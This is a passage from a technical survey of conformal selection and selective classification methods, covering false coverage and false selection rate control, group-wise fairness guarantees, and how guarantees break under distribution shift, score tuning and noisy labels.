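InfoSP has the same weakness as the Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment. With a 10% target and 300 of 1,000 cases selected, the sets need 97% coverage. A second version, InfoSCOP, uses part of the calibration data to screen out cases unlikely to have an informative set, and applies the same screen to the rest of the calibration data. If 350 new cases pass and BH selects 300 of them, the level is 10% × 300/350, so the sets need only 91.4% coverage. The screen helps most when few cases can have informative sets. When the user only wanted to avoid sets containing every label, Gazin and colleagues found no advantage, and the smaller calibration set could slightly reduce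 power.

### Two methods from May 2026

Li and colleagues' method, SCIP, first gives every case an informative candidate set, such as its two most likely labels, and then decides which sets to report. To decide, it computes a trust score for each set, which is higher when the set is more likely to contain the true label, turns the scores into p-values, and applies BH. This is essentially conformal selection with sets instead of single answers, where a set is correct if it contains the true label. SCIP corrects for selection by reporting fewer sets, so it doesn't have to enlarge them as InfoSP does.

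The table compares the methods on the 30 photographs, where an informative set has at most two labels.

| Method | Sets reported | Informative | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets, full ones dropped | 21 | 21 | 3 (14.3%) |
| Jin and Ren | 21 | 16 | 2 (9.5%) |
| InfoSP | 12 | 12 | 1 (8.3%) |
| SCIP | 21 | 21 | 2 (9.5%) |

SCIP reported informative sets for nine more cases than InfoSP did at the same 10% target. One batch of 30 is only an illustration, since a single extra miss would have raised the share of SCIP's reported sets that miss to 14.3%. The stronger evidence is a proof that SCIP keeps the FCR at or below α for any sample size and uses nearly all of the allowed error in large samples.

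Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, choose the set and decide whether to report it in one step. They first worked out the best policy for someone who knows the true probability of every label. A reported set C that contains the true label earns 1/|C|, where |C| is its number of labels, so a correct single label is worth twice as much as a correct pair. If C contains the true label with probability p, its value is

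$$\frac{p}{|C|}+\mu\,\big(p-(1-\alpha)\big)$$

Here μ is a penalty for falling short of the required coverage. The policy picks the informative set with the highest value and reports it if that value is not negative.

Suppose a photograph has three possible labels with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, α is 10%, and a set can contain at most two labels. At μ = 0.2, the most likely label alone is worth 0.42 and the best pair 0.38, so the policy reports the single label. At μ = 2, the single label is worth −0.3 and the pair 0.2, so it reports the pair. At μ = 5, both values are negative, so it reports nothing. The pair has only an 80% chance of containing the true label, but the policy can report some sets like this if others have more than a 90% chance. It uses the lowest μ that keeps the overall error rate among reported sets at or below α.

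Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities, so the practical version, OGInfoSP, uses the calibration set to adjust the policy and guarantee FCR control. Solomon and colleagues report that it has substantially higher power than earlier methods on real and simulated classification data.

### Cases that arrive one at a time

In an online setting, the system must decide on each case as it arrives, but it learns the true label soon afterwards and can add the case to its calibration data. *CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method of calibrating only on cases that pass selection to this setting. The FCR at time T is the expected share of the sets reported so far that miss the true label.

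Past cases may have influenced the current selection rule, which makes a swap harder to justify. Suppose the threshold falls each time the rule selects a case. A past case with a score of 5.5 failed when the threshold was 6. A new case with a score of 7 would have passed in its place, and the threshold would be lower today. CAP, short for Calibration after Adaptive Pick, therefore keeps only those past cases that could trade places with the new one. Its guarantee depends on the type of selection rule:

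- **Rules that depend only on past decisions.** An example is a threshold that changes with the number of cases selected so far. Many online versions of FDR control also work this way. For independent cases from one distribution, CAP guarantees both the FCR and selection-conditional coverage at every time. The exact version can discard so many past cases that some intervals become infinitely wide. If the rule only gets stricter over time, CAP can simply keep every past case that passes the current rule.
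- **Rules that depend on past scores in any order.** An example is selecting cases above the average or the 70th percentile of past scores. CAP keeps a past case if it would pass after its score and the new one trade places. Selection-conditional coverage is still exact, but the FCR has only an approximate bound.

The approximate bound is very loose. For the 70th-percentile rule and a 10% target, the FCR bound falls to 11% only with about 200,000 cases, although in simulations with 1,000 cases the FCR was already close to 10%.

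In one simulated stream, where a rule based on past decisions selected the cases, 7.6% of the intervals CAP reported up to time 900 missed the true value, against a target of 10%. Ordinary conformal intervals missed 21.0% of the time. An online method that adjusts the confidence level, much as Benjamini and Yekutieli do, missed 1.6% of the time, but its intervals were much wider.

If the distribution drifts, past cases no longer resemble the new one and both exact guarantees fail. For this case, Bao and colleagues adjust the error level after each reported interval. In the simplest version, with a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.5 points. The level stays steady only if about one interval in ten misses. Their full method combines several step sizes. Its FCR approaches the target under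 any drift if selections continue indefinitely and its learning rates shrink over time.

This guarantee allows long runs of misses if they even out later, and it takes effect slowly. With the step sizes in their experiments, from 0.008 to 0.256, the theorem still allows a gap of at least 19 percentage points after 1,000 reported intervals. The method did better than this bound when they predicted the volatility of NVIDIA's share price on days when they expected it to be high. With a 5% target, its FCR from 2005 to 2013 settled near 5%, while CAP without the adjustment exceeded the target. Adjusting the level without accounting for selection gave much wider intervals.

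## Error rates for separate classes, groups and individuals

The guarantees so far average over all the cases a classifier accepts. A bank whose classifier meets a 5% target on selective error could still have these results:

| Group | Applications decided | Wrong | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Smaller | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Both | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |

The smaller group gets a sixth of the decisions and two thirds of the mistakes.

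### The false selection rate by class and group

Rava and colleagues define a separate false selection rate for each decision and each group. For class c and group a, it is

$$\mathrm{FSR}_a^c=E\left[\frac{\#\{\text{cases in group } a \text{ wrongly assigned to } c\}}{\max(\#\{\text{cases in group } a \text{ assigned to } c\},\,1)}\right]$$

A bank with two decisions and two groups has four such rates, such as the expected share of approved women who default. Capping each rate is stricter than capping the overall one. If 2% of approvals and 8% of refusals are wrong, and the two are equally common, the overall rate is 5%. This meets an overall cap of 5%, but with a 5% cap on each decision, the bank has to withhold more refusals. Zhao and Su (2023), in *Controlling FSR in Selective Classification*, prove that separate caps are not optimal when only the overall rate matters. If the probabilities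 are known, the best rule for that purpose ranks all cases together by the probability of their most likely label.

Using the same model and threshold for everyone does not equalize error rates across groups, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. If the threshold is 0.8, and most accepted cases in one group have probabilities near 0.98 while most in the other are just above 0.8, the error rates are about 2% and 20%. Hiding the group from the model may not help. Rava and colleagues simulated mortgage applicants and set a target error rate of 10%. Half of the men defaulted, and the women's default rate ranged from 15% to 85%. Leaving out gender widened the gap between men's and women's error rates.

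### Withholding decisions group by group

Their method, fairness-adjusted selective inference (FASI), converts each confidence score into an "R-value" that has the same meaning in every group. Take a new case in group a with score s for class c. Let nₐ be the number of calibration cases in the group, and Wₐ(s) the number of those that score at least s but don't belong to class c. Let mₐ be the number of new cases in the group, and Aₐ(s) the number of those that score at least s. Then

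$$R=\frac{1+W_a(s)}{n_a+1}\times\frac{m_a}{A_a(s)}$$

If a lower-scoring case in the same group has a smaller R-value, the higher-scoring case takes that value instead. FASI assigns a case to class c if its R-value for c is at most α, and withholds the decision if no class qualifies.

The formula is the error estimate from conformal selection with the clipped score, computed within one group instead of over the whole batch. Cases within a group are exchangeable, so when the bank selects for one class, the proof for conformal selection also shows that each group's false selection rate is at most α. Rava and colleagues use a different proof, and their bound has an extra factor that is usually close to 1.

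They prefer a single cutoff on R-values because they think a different score threshold for each group could confuse users and raise concerns about discrimination. But the two approaches lead to the same decisions, so two applicants with the same confidence score may still be treated differently because they belong to different groups.

Rava and colleagues tested FASI on records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had collected the records to study COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among them, 56% of the 3,175 Black defendants and 41% of the 2,997 others reoffended within two years. The task was to identify future reoffenders, so a false selection was a selected person who did not reoffend. The researchers set targets of 15% to 30% for the false selection rate and averaged results over 1,000 random splits. With one threshold for everyone,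 the overall rate was close to the target, but it was always below the target for Black defendants and above it for the others. FASI kept the rate at the target for both groups and withheld almost the same share of decisions overall as the single threshold did.

Groups can have equal error rates among decided cases and still get decisions at different rates. To lower the smaller group's error rate from 20% to 5%, the bank might have to withhold decisions on most of that group's applicants, who would then wait longer for a loan. FASI minimizes the total number of withheld decisions but does not limit how unevenly they are distributed between groups.

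*Beyond Procedure* (2026) illustrates this problem with prediction sets for photographs of people. Calibrating a separate cutoff for each age group raised coverage for older people from 84.6% to 89.0%. But the share of older people with a single-label set fell from 19% to zero, while for younger people it rose from 50% to 67%. When a vision-language model used the sets to choose labels, its accuracy for older people was 70% with a single cutoff. With separate cutoffs it was 65%, about the same as without sets.

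### Errors among people who belong to a class

The false selection rate is calculated among people who receive the same decision, but a patient may care more about the error rate among people with the same true condition. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 patients sick, 50 of them wrongly, and labels another 50 healthy, all correctly. The false selection rate is 5% for the "sick" label and 0% for the "healthy" label. But among the 100 healthy patients who received a label, the error rate is 50%.

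In October 2026, Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, published a method that limits this kind of error for both classes. If Y is the true class, the selective type I and type II errors are

$$R_1=P(\text{wrong}\mid Y=1,\ \text{decided}),\qquad R_2=P(\text{wrong}\mid Y=2,\ \text{decided})$$

The method, NPI, uses two thresholds and a score that is higher for class 1. It assigns cases scoring above the upper threshold to class 1 and cases scoring at or below the lower threshold to class 2, and makes no decision on cases in between.

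1. For every pair of thresholds, NPI counts the errors e and the correct decisions k among the calibration cases of each true class.
2. For each class, it measures the evidence that the error rate is below the target α, by comparing how well lower error rates r explain the counts with how well α does:

$$B=\frac{\int_0^\alpha r^e(1-r)^k\,dr}{\alpha^{e+1}(1-\alpha)^k}$$

3. A pair passes if B exceeds a critical value in both classes.
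4. NPI takes the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold found among the passing pairs. (If they cross, it uses the upper threshold for both and decides every case.)

The combined pair also passes. In class 1, it makes the same errors as the passing pair that supplied the lower threshold, and at least as many correct decisions. In class 2, the same is true when it is compared with the pair that supplied the upper threshold.

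Searching thousands of pairs would normally require a correction for multiple tests. NPI avoids this by comparing all the pairs in a class with one random sequence, in which each decision is wrong with probability α. Rava and Gang prove that a pair that makes m decisions and has a true error rate above α looks no better than the first m steps of this sequence. Such a pair can therefore pass only if B exceeds the critical value somewhere along the sequence. NPI sets the critical value so that the probability of this, which can be calculated exactly, is small enough.

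Both selective errors are within their targets with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. This guarantee requires the cases within each class to be independent, and the score and targets to be chosen without the calibration data. It still holds if the proportions of the two classes change after calibration, because each error rate depends on only one class.

Some pairs of targets require more withholding because the classes overlap. Suppose each class's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the means are 2 apart. A classifier that decides every case can limit errors to 10% in one class only by allowing 24% in the other. To limit both to 10%, even an ideal rule based on the true distributions must withhold 19.4% of decisions. In simulations with 500 calibration cases per class, NPI withheld 42.2%, because it also requires evidence that the errors are below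 their targets. With means 3 apart, the ideal rule withheld nothing and NPI withheld only 1.7%.

On the COMPAS data, Rava and Gang compared NPI with two versions of Learn then Test, using 4,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.05. Holm's method refines the Bonferroni correction. The table shows the share of decisions withheld, averaged over 1,000 random splits.

| Target for both errors | NPI | Fixed sequence | Holm |
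|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |

A court that wanted both error rates below 20% would therefore get almost no decisions from this model. NPI made no decisions in 570 of the 1,000 splits.

### Small groups in a hierarchy

A group with very few calibration cases can't get a useful threshold of its own. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) proposed arranging groups in a tree. For example, hard physics questions are a subgroup of physics questions, which are a subgroup of all questions. The method sets its thresholds with the exact binomial bound rather than conformal risk control, as the title suggests. It divides δ by the number of groups in the tree so that all the bounds hold simultaneously.

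The method first checks a new question against the threshold for its smallest group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the question fails it, the method checks the question against the next larger group's threshold. The model withholds its answer only if the question fails at every level. The tree excludes groups with fewer than 30 calibration cases, so their questions start one level higher.

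The questions that reach a larger group are harder than average because the easy ones have already been answered in smaller groups. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate each larger group only on the questions left unanswered in its subgroups. This is intended to guarantee that at most a share α of the answers given at each level are wrong.

This guarantee does not extend to a small group that relies on a larger group's threshold. Suppose the threshold for physics accepts answers to 100 leftover questions, of which 90 come from a large subgroup and 10 from a small one. If four of the 90 answers and five of the 10 are wrong, the overall error rate is 9%, within a 10% target, but the small subgroup's rate is 50%. Even a small group with its own certified threshold is not fully protected, because the larger group's threshold may accept answers that the small group's threshold rejected.

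The proof also has a gap, because at each level the method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the search. A formal guarantee would need such a correction or fixed sequence testing. The version used in the main experiments reuses the same calibration data at every level, which can add further error. Salem and colleagues estimate this added error at below 1% on average, but as high as 34% in the worst case on their smaller dataset.

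A test of the method on ARC-Challenge set a 10% error target and sorted questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own confidence. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B answered 85% of questions, and its test error exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 random splits. With the hierarchy, the error exceeded 10% in none of the splits, but the model answered only 48% of questions. Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. A single threshold set to answer the same share of questions controlled error in the three groups about as well as the hierarchy did, although choosing that threshold required knowing the hierarchy's acceptance rate on the test questions.

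Salem and colleagues also warn that a group with a high underlying error rate will get fewer answers at any target. They recommend monitoring acceptance rates by group along with error rates.

### Why no guarantee covers a single patient

A patient might want a guarantee for people exactly like them. For prediction sets, this means that P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) is at least 1 − α at every input x. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a method can guarantee this for every distribution only if its sets are uninformative. The argument applies when the same input never occurs twice, as with medical scans.

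1. Choose any input x and any label y, however implausible y is for x.
2. Change the true distribution slightly. With a tiny probability ε, a case is now exactly (x, y), and otherwise it comes from the original distribution.
3. In the changed distribution, every case with input x has label y. Since the promise covers every distribution, C(x) must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
4. The chance that any of n calibration cases comes from the added point is at most nε. If ε is small enough, the method almost always sees the same data as before, so it can't tell which distribution it faces.
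5. Under the original distribution, C(x) must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. This is true for every ε above zero, so the probability is at least 1 − α.
6. Since x and y were arbitrary, every label must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α, at every input.

With the labels "healthy" and "sick" and α = 10%, each label is in the set at least 90% of the time, so both are in it at least 80% of the time, whatever the scan shows. A method that ignored the scan and returned both labels 90% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, would do as well. The result applies even if the true distribution is simple, because the method also has to work for every other distribution.

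The same argument restricts a selective classifier even more. Suppose it guarantees a selective error of at most 10% at every input. If it sometimes answers "healthy" or "sick" at x, then at most 10% of those answers can differ from "healthy", and at most 10% can differ from "sick". But every answer differs from one of the two, so the classifier can never answer.

A doctor can say that at most 5% of the classifier's answers are wrong among patients like those in the calibration set. To say that a particular patient's answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the doctor needs a further assumption, such as that patients with similar scans have similar risks.

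A weaker guarantee would keep the error rate at or below α in every set of patients that makes up at least a share s of the population. A crude method achieves this by lowering the overall error level to αs. Even if all the misses fall in one such set, its error rate is at most αs/s = α. For α = s = 10%, this requires 99% coverage overall. For numerical outcomes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that distribution-free methods can't do much better than this crude method.

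### Guarantees for chosen groups

The impossibility proof depends on the calibration set containing no case with the same input as the new case. If a hospital divides patients into a few groups in advance, each group can have many calibration cases. Cases within a group are exchangeable, so an ordinary prediction set calibrated on that group has coverage of at least 1 − α within it.

Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group separately, and the groups can depend on the true label. To cover sick and healthy patients separately, the method compares the score for "sick" only with the scores of sick calibration patients, and the score for "healthy" only with those of healthy ones. A hospital can similarly certify a separate confidence threshold for each group, dividing δ by the number of groups if all the certificates must hold at once.

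The guarantee describes an average over the group. Thresholds calibrated by age may leave a high error rate among women or people with diabetes, and a patient can belong to several of these groups. Narrower groups match a patient more closely but contain fewer calibration cases. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, so 10,000 calibration patients would average only about ten per group.

The hospital also has to know which groups to protect. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) trains a neural network to find groups with poor coverage, which may involve combinations of features that nobody thought to name. Such groups can be harder to interpret than ones defined by age or sex, so the hospital may struggle to explain to a patient which group they belong to.

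## When the assumptions fail

A hospital that uses last year's patients to set a threshold for this year's assumes that the two groups are alike. The guarantees also assume that the calibration labels are correct and that nobody used them to choose the score. When one of these assumptions fails, the error rate may rise by a tenth or quadruple. Some repairs don't require new labels.

### Bad cases become more common

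Suppose a fixed threshold selects 80% of active compounds and 1% of inactive ones. In a library of 10,000 compounds, 10% of them active, it selects 800 active compounds and 90 inactive ones, so 10% of the selections are false. In another library of the same size, with only 1% active, it selects 80 active compounds and 99 inactive ones, so 55% of the selections are false. The model separates active from inactive compounds equally well in both libraries, but a guarantee on the error rate from the first does not apply to the second.

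Conformal selection suffers much less because it uses the new batch to set its threshold. Let F(t) be the share of bad cases with confidence of at least t, and suppose it is the same in both populations. Let b_cal and b_new be the shares of bad cases in the calibration population and the new one. With the clipped score, the method expects about m × b_cal × F(t) bad cases above t in a batch of m, while the true number is about m × b_new × F(t). It divides its figure by the number of new cases above t, which it can count directly. The only error is therefore in the numerator:

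$$\frac{\text{true error rate}}{\text{estimated error rate}}\approx\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{cal}}}$$

For the two libraries this ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so a 10% target gives an FDR of at most 11%. The method would estimate that 50% of the selections at the old threshold are false, close to the true 55%, so it would move to a stricter threshold.

*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) makes this argument exact. If K of the n calibration cases are bad, conformal selection with the clipped score selects the same cases as a method that calibrates only on bad cases and runs at level α(n + 1)/(K + 1). That method's FDR is at most its level times b_new. Averaging over K gives an FDR of at most α × b_new/b_cal.

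If 90% of the calibration cases are bad, the ratio of the share of bad cases among new cases to their share in the calibration set can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The ratio can be large when bad cases are rare in the calibration set, for instance because chemists have filled a historical dataset with their successes. If 20% of the calibration compounds and 80% of the new ones are inactive, the ratio is 4, and Choi shows that the FDR can approach 40% with a 10% target. Selective classifiers are vulnerable because their bad cases are wrong answers, which are usually a minority. If the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 15%, a 2% target can turn into an error rate of 6%.

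One repair is to calibrate only on bad cases, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on either share. But this makes the p-values coarser. With k bad calibration cases, no p-value can be below 1/(k + 1), so BH must select at least m/(α(k + 1)) cases or none. With 199 inactive calibration compounds, 1,000 new compounds and a 10% target, the minimum is 50. If only 30 of the new compounds are active, any selection is at least 40% false, so to keep the average at 10% the method has to select nothing in at least three quarters of such batches.

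Another remedy is to label a random pilot sample of the new cases. In an example from Choi, 199 of 999 calibration compounds are inactive, so conformal selection with a 10% target is equivalent to calibrating on inactive compounds at a 50% level. A pilot of 100 new compounds, 80 of them inactive, lowers that level to 12.5%. The chemist can compute the p-values from the 80 inactive pilot compounds alone, or add the 199 older ones for finer p-values.

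Using the older compounds assumes that inactive compounds score alike in both populations, and even a small difference can make most selections false. With 999 inactive calibration compounds and a 10% target, BH can make a selection as soon as 1% of the batch outscores all of them. Suppose that slightly more than 1% of a huge library belongs to a new chemical family that is inactive but gets very high scores, and that hardly any of the other compounds are active. Nearly every selection is then false. A pilot sample used alone avoids the problem because it comes from the new library. Choi also derives a correction that makes pooling safe, but the corrected method never adds to the selections made with the pilot sample alone.

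### The mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a hospital might calibrate a classifier on patients of whom 20% are over 65, then use it in a clinic where 50% are. The hospital can correct for this by weighting each calibration case by how common its kind of input is among the new cases, divided by how common it is among the calibration cases. Patients over 65 get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

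Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, replace the counts in the conformal p-value with sums of these weights, w(x):

$$p_j=\frac{w(X_j)+\sum_{i\le n} w(X_i)\,1\{V_i<\hat V_j\}}{w(X_j)+\sum_{i\le n} w(X_i)}$$

If 80 calibration patients are younger, with weight 0.625 each, and 20 are older, with weight 2.5 each, the weights add up to 100. If three wrong calibration answers, two for younger patients and one for an older one, have higher confidence than the answer for a new older patient, the weighted p-value is (2.5 + 1.25 + 2.5)/102.5 = 6.1%, compared with 4/101 = 4.0% without weights. The proof is similar to the one for ordinary p-values. If we know the n + 1 cases but not their order, the probability that a particular case is the new one is proportional to its weight, instead of being the same for every case.

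BH also requires the p-values to be positively dependent (PRDS), and weights can destroy this property. Suppose 99 calibration cases and two new ones all have a weight of 1. Two wrong calibration answers have higher confidence than new answer A, and ten have higher confidence than new answer B, so the p-values are 3% and 11%. Now replace one right calibration answer with a wrong one that has a weight of 50 and a confidence between those of A and B. The heavy case increases the denominator of both p-values but the numerator of only B's, so A's p-value falls to 2% while B's rises to 41%. Without weights, A's p-value would have stayed at 3%.

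Jin and Candès proved that weighted p-values are not always PRDS. BH still met its target in all their experiments, and they left open whether it always would. In November 2026, Lim's *Almost Controlled* showed that BH can miss its target. In one counterexample with 80 calibration cases, eight new cases and a 10% target, the FDR is 11.4%. This counterexample requires extreme weights, the largest being 137 times the smallest.

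More ordinary weights seem to do little harm. Let B be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In a simplified large-sample model, Lim searched for the worst cases with B at most a tenth of n, and never found an FDR above α(1 + 0.17√(Bm/(nα))), where α is the target. With B = 10, m = 100 new cases, n = 10,000 calibration cases and α = 10%, that limit is 11.7%. The bound Lim proved is much looser and allows an FDR of more than 80% for the same numbers.

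### Weighted conformalized selection

Weighted conformalized selection, also from Jin and Candès, guarantees FDR control for any sample size when the weights are known. It gives each new case its own p-value limit:

1. Compute the weighted p-value pⱼ of every new case j.
2. Add case j to the calibration set and recompute the other p-values. Let Rⱼ be the number of cases that BH would select if the p-value of case j were zero.
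3. Keep case j if pⱼ ≤ αRⱼ/m.
4. Draw one random number ξ between 0 and 1. Find the largest r for which at least r of the kept cases have ξRⱼ ≤ r, and select those cases.

As in the proof for conformal selection, a bad case's true score can replace the score used for it without changing Rⱼ. Given the unordered set of the n calibration cases and case j, Rⱼ doesn't depend on which of them is the new case, so it carries no information about pⱼ. The chance that pⱼ is at most αRⱼ/m is therefore at most αRⱼ/m. The fourth step ensures that a false selection adds at most 1/Rⱼ to the false discovery proportion on average. Each case then contributes at most α/m to the FDR, and the m cases together contribute at most α.

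Setting ξ to 1 removes the randomness and keeps the guarantee, but this version selected no one in simulations of who would benefit from a treatment.

Jin and Candès tested the method on the HIV compounds. To imitate chemists who screen the most promising compounds first, they made compounds with high predicted activity more likely to enter the calibration set. Across 200 runs with the true weights, the FDR met targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from random fluctuation. The method also met its targets on pairs of drugs and proteins. In a third test, the task was to predict which of a bank's phone calls would win a client, and older, married and well-educated people were more common among the new cases than in the calibration set. The method and BH gave different results on at most five of about 3,700 cases, so the method's extra steps may matter little in practice.

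Users rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them without labels by training a second model to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. The model's predicted odds that an input is new are proportional to the estimated weights. If the user estimates the weights on separate data and they are off by at most a factor of γ, the FDR is at most about αγ², where α is the target FDR. For a 10% target, this limit is 14.4% when γ is 1.2 and 40% when γ is 2.

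*Beyond Validity* compares several estimates of the weights used to correct for distribution shift in anomaly detection data. Under the strongest linear shift, ignoring the shift gave a median FDR of about 2.5 times the target. The median was 0.51 times the target with the true weights, 0.57 with weights from logistic regression (a linear model), and 0.68 with weights from a random forest. Logistic regression was less reliable under nonlinear shift. Its median FDR was 0.94 times the target, but its average FDR exceeded the target for 12 of the 24 combinations of dataset and scoring method.

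Weighting the calibration examples cannot correct for a kind of input that the calibration set could never contain. If the hospital calibrated only on adults, it has no evidence about how often the classifier errs on children.

### The same input comes to mean something else

Suppose a new strain of a disease produces scans that used to indicate a harmless condition. The hospital has labelled scans from last year and unlabelled scans from this year. These data would look exactly the same if the new strain did not exist. A method that uses only these data therefore makes the same decisions whether or not the strain exists, so it can't be valid when the strain exists without also withholding answers when it doesn't. The hospital has to label some of this year's scans, preferably a random sample, and recalibrate on them. If labels arrive soon after each decision, an online method such as CAP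 can adjust its error level over time.

An epidemic can also change the relation between input and label, but in a more predictable way. When flu is common, a larger share of patients with the same cough have flu, so weighting patients by their symptoms is the wrong correction. If flu produces the same symptoms as before, the methods for a change in the share of bad cases apply instead. You can't always tell from unlabelled inputs alone which kind of change has happened, but a small random sample of new labels can help.

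### Tuning the score on the calibration data

Analysts can break exchangeability by choosing a score after seeing the p-values it gives. Suppose an analyst has 20 useless, independent scores and calibrates each on cases the classifier got wrong. With any one score, a wrong answer has a 5% chance of getting a p-value of at most 0.05. If the analyst reports the smallest of the 20 p-values, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Real scores are usually correlated, which reduces the problem, but the p-values from the selected score are still too small.

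Choi warns that the guarantees for different calibration rules also do not apply when an analyst runs all the rules and keeps the one with the best selections.

The simplest repair is to choose the score on separate labelled data, but this leaves fewer cases for calibration. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (Bai and Jin, 2024) uses the same data for both. The procedure must treat the calibration cases and the new case alike, so that swapping any two of them only swaps their scores. The new case is then no more likely than a calibration case to have a favourable score, even though the analyst used all of them to choose the scoring model. Because the tuning can differ between new cases, each gets its own limit, and a pruning step follows, like the one in weighted conformalized selection.

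Bai and Jin describe three versions. One picks the most powerful of several trained models, another trains a single model on all the labelled data, and the third does both and usually has the highest power. All three keep the FDR below the target for any sample size and improved power in the experiments.

Tuning a few parameters on many labeled cases may do little harm even without a correction. Qin and colleagues chose both the coefficients of a linear model and the threshold to find as many good cases as possible in the calibration set. Their proof covers only large samples, but the FDR stayed under control in simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and five input variables. An analyst who tunes only the threshold can use Learn then Test, which corrects for the search over thresholds.

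### Screening the new cases first

A doctor may screen only heavy smokers for lung cancer. Suppose 1% of all healthy patients have a risk score above 0.9, but 5% of healthy heavy smokers do. If the doctor compares heavy smokers with all healthy calibration patients, 5% of the healthy heavy smokers will get a p-value of 0.01 or less.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2024) correct this in *Conformalized Multiple Testing after Data-dependent Selection* by applying the same screen to the calibration cases, as SCOP does for prediction intervals. They tested the method on four datasets with 1,000 calibration cases, 2,000 new cases and a 10% target. The screen kept the 70% of cases with the lowest values of one input variable. Each cell of the table gives the FDR, then the share of good cases that the method found, out of those that passed the screen.

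| Task | All calibration cases | Screened calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone (a shellfish) | 24.8%, 51.7% | 6.7%, 11.3% |
| Census records | 13.9%, 30.3% | 7.1%, 15.3% |
| Card fraud | 12.6%, 86.7% | 8.9%, 85.9% |
| Staff promotion | 19.7%, 35.7% | 7.4%, 19.6% |

In three of the tasks, much of the apparent power came from exceeding the error target. On card fraud, where the model separates good cases from bad ones well, the correction barely reduced power.

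The guarantee is exact for the same kinds of screen as SCOP's guarantee, including screens that select the K highest or lowest cases in the batch. A screen that compares each case with the batch average needs a different calibration set for each case. Each p-value is then valid by itself, but Wang and colleagues have no proof that BH controls the FDR when applied to these p-values. BH did control the FDR in their tests, and they also give a slower method that provably controls it.

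### Using one calibration set for many batches

Choi notes that the FDR guarantee for conformal selection may not hold once the calibration scores are fixed. Suppose a calibration set would contain ten wrong answers above some threshold on average. By chance, about 7% of calibration sets contain five or fewer. The estimate then uses at most 5 + 1 = 6 instead of 10, so the true error rate at that threshold is at least 1.7 times the estimate. A company that keeps using such a set will tend to accept too many wrong answers in each batch.

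A larger calibration set or a certified threshold reduces this risk. Neither protects against it if an analyst checks the errors in the first few batches and then adjusts the score on the old calibration set, because that adjustment is another form of tuning.

### Wrong labels

The effect of labelling errors depends on their direction. If reviewers miss a fifth of the classifier's mistakes, an apparent error rate of 5% is really 6.25%. If they wrongly mark 2% of right answers as mistakes, the classifier's apparent error rate will be at least 2%, however good it is. A method with a 1% target would have to withhold nearly every prediction.

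*Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) corrects for this by weighting the calibration cases. The method needs to know how often each true label turns into each recorded one, and assumes that this doesn't depend on the input. For an answer k, the weight is

$$w_k(x)=\frac{P(\text{true label}\ne k\mid x)}{P(\text{recorded label}\ne k\mid x)}$$

Suppose there are two labels and 5% of each are recorded as the other. An answer with a 98% chance of being right has a 2% chance of being wrong but a 6.8% chance of appearing wrong, so its weight, the ratio of the two, is 0.29. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the weight is 0.98. The correction therefore matters most for confident answers, whose apparent mistakes are often labelling errors. However, the weights are calculated from a model's estimates of these probabilities, so validity now depends on the model, and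 the proof with estimated weights is for large samples. Having experts check the labels again is safer if the hospital can afford it.

### Several scans of one patient

Suppose a hospital calibrates on 100 scans, ten from each of ten patients, and each patient's scans all have the same score. A new patient's scan has the highest score with probability 1/11, because there are 11 patients. Its conformal p-value is then 1/101, because the calculation counts the 100 scans as separate cases. A p-value of about 1% therefore occurs about 9% of the time.

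The hospital can fix this by using one randomly chosen scan per patient in both the calibration set and the new batch. That leaves only ten calibration cases here, which accurately reflects the amount of independent evidence.

Some dependence in the data is harmless. SCoRE, the e-value method of Bai and Jin, needs only exchangeability, so it allows some dependent data, such as predictions for the nodes of a network. If a hospital labels a random part of its archive, the guarantee holds for the unlabeled scans even when some patients have scans in both parts. But the guarantee doesn't extend to patients outside the archive.

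### Labels only for accepted cases

A bank sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it lends to. In similar examples from Jin and Candès, colleges see results only for the students they admitted, and chemists know the activity only of the compounds they screened.

If past decisions depended only on recorded information, the selection they caused is a covariate shift, and each accepted case gets a weight of one over its probability of having been accepted. If a bank approved 80% of applicants with steady jobs and 20% of the others, the approved applicants in those groups get weights of 1.25 and 5. Applicants whom the bank would never have accepted have no usable weight, because their acceptance probability is zero.

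Weighting also fails if loan officers relied on something they did not record, such as an impression from an interview. Suppose they approved half of the applicants with a certain file, and 4% of those approved defaulted, while 12% of those rejected would have defaulted. The true default rate for that file is 8%, but the rate in the bank's data is 4%, and weighting cannot correct it because every applicant with that file gets the same weight. The bank can measure the true rate only by approving some applicants at random.

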